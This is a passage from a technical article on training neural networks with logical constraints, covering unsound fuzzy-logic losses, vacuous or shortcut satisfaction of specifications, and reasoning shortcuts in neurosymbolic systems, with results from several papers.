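The gains on the first two specifications came with considerably lower accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 89.8% without logic to 79.2% with DL2 and 75.2% with the fuzzy logic. On traffic signs, accuracy hardly changed. The best fuzzy logic there was Łukasiewicz, which is unsound for "or".

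In the last row, where pixels could change by up to 0.4, the attack again missed many violations. It found none in any test image for either logic, but Marabou found counterexamples for 283 of 500 images with DL2. Marabou proved the specification for only 73 images with DL2 and 27 with the fuzzy logic. (The paper reports 20.5% and 9.2% because it leaves out images on which Marabou timed out.) When pixels could change by at most 0.1, Marabou proved the specification for at least 495 of the 500 images with each logic, so networks trained for a large region may provably satisfy the specification only in a smaller one.

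### True formulas that say too little

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan also point out that a network can satisfy the specification they verified, "the correct class scores at least 3", by giving every class a score above 3. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of them changes neither the prediction loss nor the predicted class. The 2026 results for strong robustness have the same weakness. On Fashion-MNIST, STL reached 99.0% for strong robustness but 0.0% when the correct class had to score highest.

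This failure differs from unsoundness. An unsound loss can be zero when the formula is false, as when Łukasiewicz logic gives (u ≤ 3) or (v ≤ 3) full truth at (5, 5). Evaluating the two comparisons directly reveals the mistake, and a better loss removes it. A network that raises every score passes such a check because its formula is true, but the formula doesn't express what its designers wanted. They need a stronger formula or more labelled data.

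Implications are especially easy to satisfy vacuously, because "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained networks on CIFAR-10 with rules such as "if the probability of cat is at least 0.1, then dog is at least as probable as frog". Training with Łukasiewicz logic raised satisfaction under attack from 37.0% to 97.1%, but accuracy fell from 62.8% to 18.7%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The networks had learned to keep the probability of "cat" low even for pictures of cats. Training with DL2 did not reduce accuracy, which was 65.5%, but the networks satisfied the rules under attack for only 61.7% of images.

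The problem doesn't always show in the accuracy. Another MNIST specification had two parts. The first said that if the even digits together had a probability of at least 0.6, then the even digits other than the correct one had to be at least three times as probable as all the odd digits together. The second said the same with odd and even swapped. Since about half the digits are even, each premise should be false about half the time. With four of the fuzzy logics, the first premise was true for every image and the second was never true. (The paper's explanation swaps odd and even.) Attacks found almost no violations, and accuracy stayed near 91%.

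A network can do this by giving a handwritten 3 the probability 0.25 and each of the five even digits 0.15. Its answer is still 3, but the even digits total 0.75, three times the odd total. The formula is true, although the network's probabilities imply that an odd digit is probably even.

### Recording how a formula is satisfied

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed a task in which a vacuous solution is easy to recognise. They removed the labels from all the 6s in the MNIST training data and added the rule "if the image turned upside down is a 9, then the image is a 6". The network was supposed to use what it knew about 9s to learn to recognise 6s. Instead, networks trained with existing methods learned not to recognise an upside-down 6 as a 9.

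The DL2 product helps explain this. Suppose an upside-down 6 gets a probability of 0.8 for "9", while the original image gets 0.01 for "6". If the rule requires the first probability to be 0 or the second to be 1, the violations are 0.8 and 0.99, and the loss is their product. The slope of the loss with respect to each violation equals the other violation, so gradient descent lowers the probability of "9" somewhat faster than it raises the probability of "6". As the first violation shrinks, the slope that raises the probability of "6" shrinks with it. The prediction loss also works against the intended solution, because no labelled image is a 6.

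Li and colleagues replace the product with a weighted average. If the two parts of an "or" have violations S₁ and S₂, its cost is

τS₁ + (1 − τ)S₂, with τ between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts τ along with the network to make this loss small. The final weight shows which part of the formula makes it true. For "and", training adjusts the weights to make the loss large, so that they concentrate on the worst violation. Li and colleagues also replace the fixed balance between the logical and prediction losses with one that adapts to the average logical loss.

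Once the weights have converged, the loss for an "or" is the smallest violation among its parts and the loss for an "and" is the largest, so the loss is zero exactly when the specification is satisfied. Before then, an "and" can have zero loss while a part with weight 0 is still false, and an "or" can have a positive loss although one part is true.

The next table shows the results for MNIST. The first three columns of numbers cover only the sixes. Accuracy must have been measured on all ten digits, because it is near 90% even for networks that recognise no sixes.

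| Method | Rule holds (%) | Premise false (%) | Recognised as 6 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 89.4 |
| DL2 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 89.3 |
| Semantic loss | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 85.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 98.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 | 98.8 |

Networks trained with the semantic loss and with the new method satisfy the rule almost equally often, but only those trained with the new method learn to recognise a 6. On USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits, the network trained with the new method recognised 75.2% of the sixes, while those trained with the other methods again recognised none.

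The new loss doesn't rule out the vacuous solution, where it is still zero. Adjusting τ even favours whichever part has the smaller violation, which is the premise in the example above. But the new loss does change the path that training takes. With τ = 0.5, the pressure to recognise the 6 doesn't shrink as the probability of "9" falls, because each part's slope depends only on its own weight. The success on this task is therefore an experimental result that may not carry over to other rules.

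Li and colleagues also reported better results on three other tasks. For example, they required the total probability of each superclass of CIFAR-100, such as "people", to be 0 or 1. The constraint held for 81 to 88% of images with their method and 31 to 78% with DL2, depending on the network. They measured satisfaction at data points, allowing a small tolerance, and used neither attacks nor proofs.

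### Correct answers from wrong concepts

Some systems use a network to recognise concepts, such as the digits in two images, and then apply logical rules to derive an answer, such as their sum. The training labels usually give only the answers, so the network may learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it misidentifies the concepts but still satisfies the rules. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies when such shortcuts arise and how to prevent them.

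A case called MNIST-Half shows how this can happen. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, describe it with images of the digits 0 to 4 and four kinds of training example: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two determine how the network must read 0 and 1. The other two leave three possibilities:

| Image shows | Intended reading | First shortcut | Second shortcut |
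|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

With the first shortcut, the network reads 2 + 3 as 3 + 2 and 2 + 4 as 3 + 3, so both sums are correct. If it assigns these readings probability 1, every training formula also has probability 1 and the semantic loss is exactly zero. But the same network would read 3 + 4 as 2 + 3 and answer 5 instead of 7. Both shortcuts give two different digits the same label, so requiring a different label for each digit would leave only the intended reading.

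More data doesn't always prevent shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues consider a task with three bits, where the label says whether their sum is odd or even. Each label fits four of the eight combinations, so even a complete dataset doesn't determine the bits. They trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on this task until each had 30 nearly optimal runs, and all of those runs had learned a shortcut. When they trained on sums of two digits, using all 100 pairs, the share of runs that had learned a shortcut was between 83% and 100%.

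Processing each bit or digit separately eliminated the shortcuts in both tasks, but shortcuts remained when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 digit pairs. In that case, Marconato and colleagues found that the three systems had F1 scores between 85% and 99% on the sums but below 1% on the digits, where 100% means no mistakes.

Shortcuts also occur when a system is guaranteed to obey its rules. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog to choose a car's actions based on real driving scenes, with rules such as "if the car stops, it does not move forward". The system scored 71.4% on the actions but only 39.4% on the 21 concepts it used to infer them. Training on labels for the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5% and lowered the action score to 68.2%.

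They illustrate the danger with a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights stops correctly every time. If engineers reuse it in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, it may drive into pedestrians.

A few labels can be very effective. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes networks that compare each input with labelled examples called prototypes. With one labelled example per digit, DeepProbLog's F1 score for the digits rose from 4% to 96% on the task with 16 pairs. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) treats vacuous satisfaction and wrong concepts as two forms of the same problem, because in both the network makes the rules true in an unintended way. It reports that linking each network output to a single logical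 atom reduces both.

Takemura and colleagues look for shortcuts before training begins. Their program searches for every reading that satisfies the rules, and adds constraints if it finds more than the intended one. Suppose the network must assign the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four kinds of image, using each label once. The rules are that the first and last labels sum to 3, and so do the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy both rules. Fixing the second label at 1 leaves two of them. (The paper gives four, which is correct only if labels may repeat.) Fixing the first label as well leaves one. The check can take exponential time, because deciding whether the intended reading is the only one is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.
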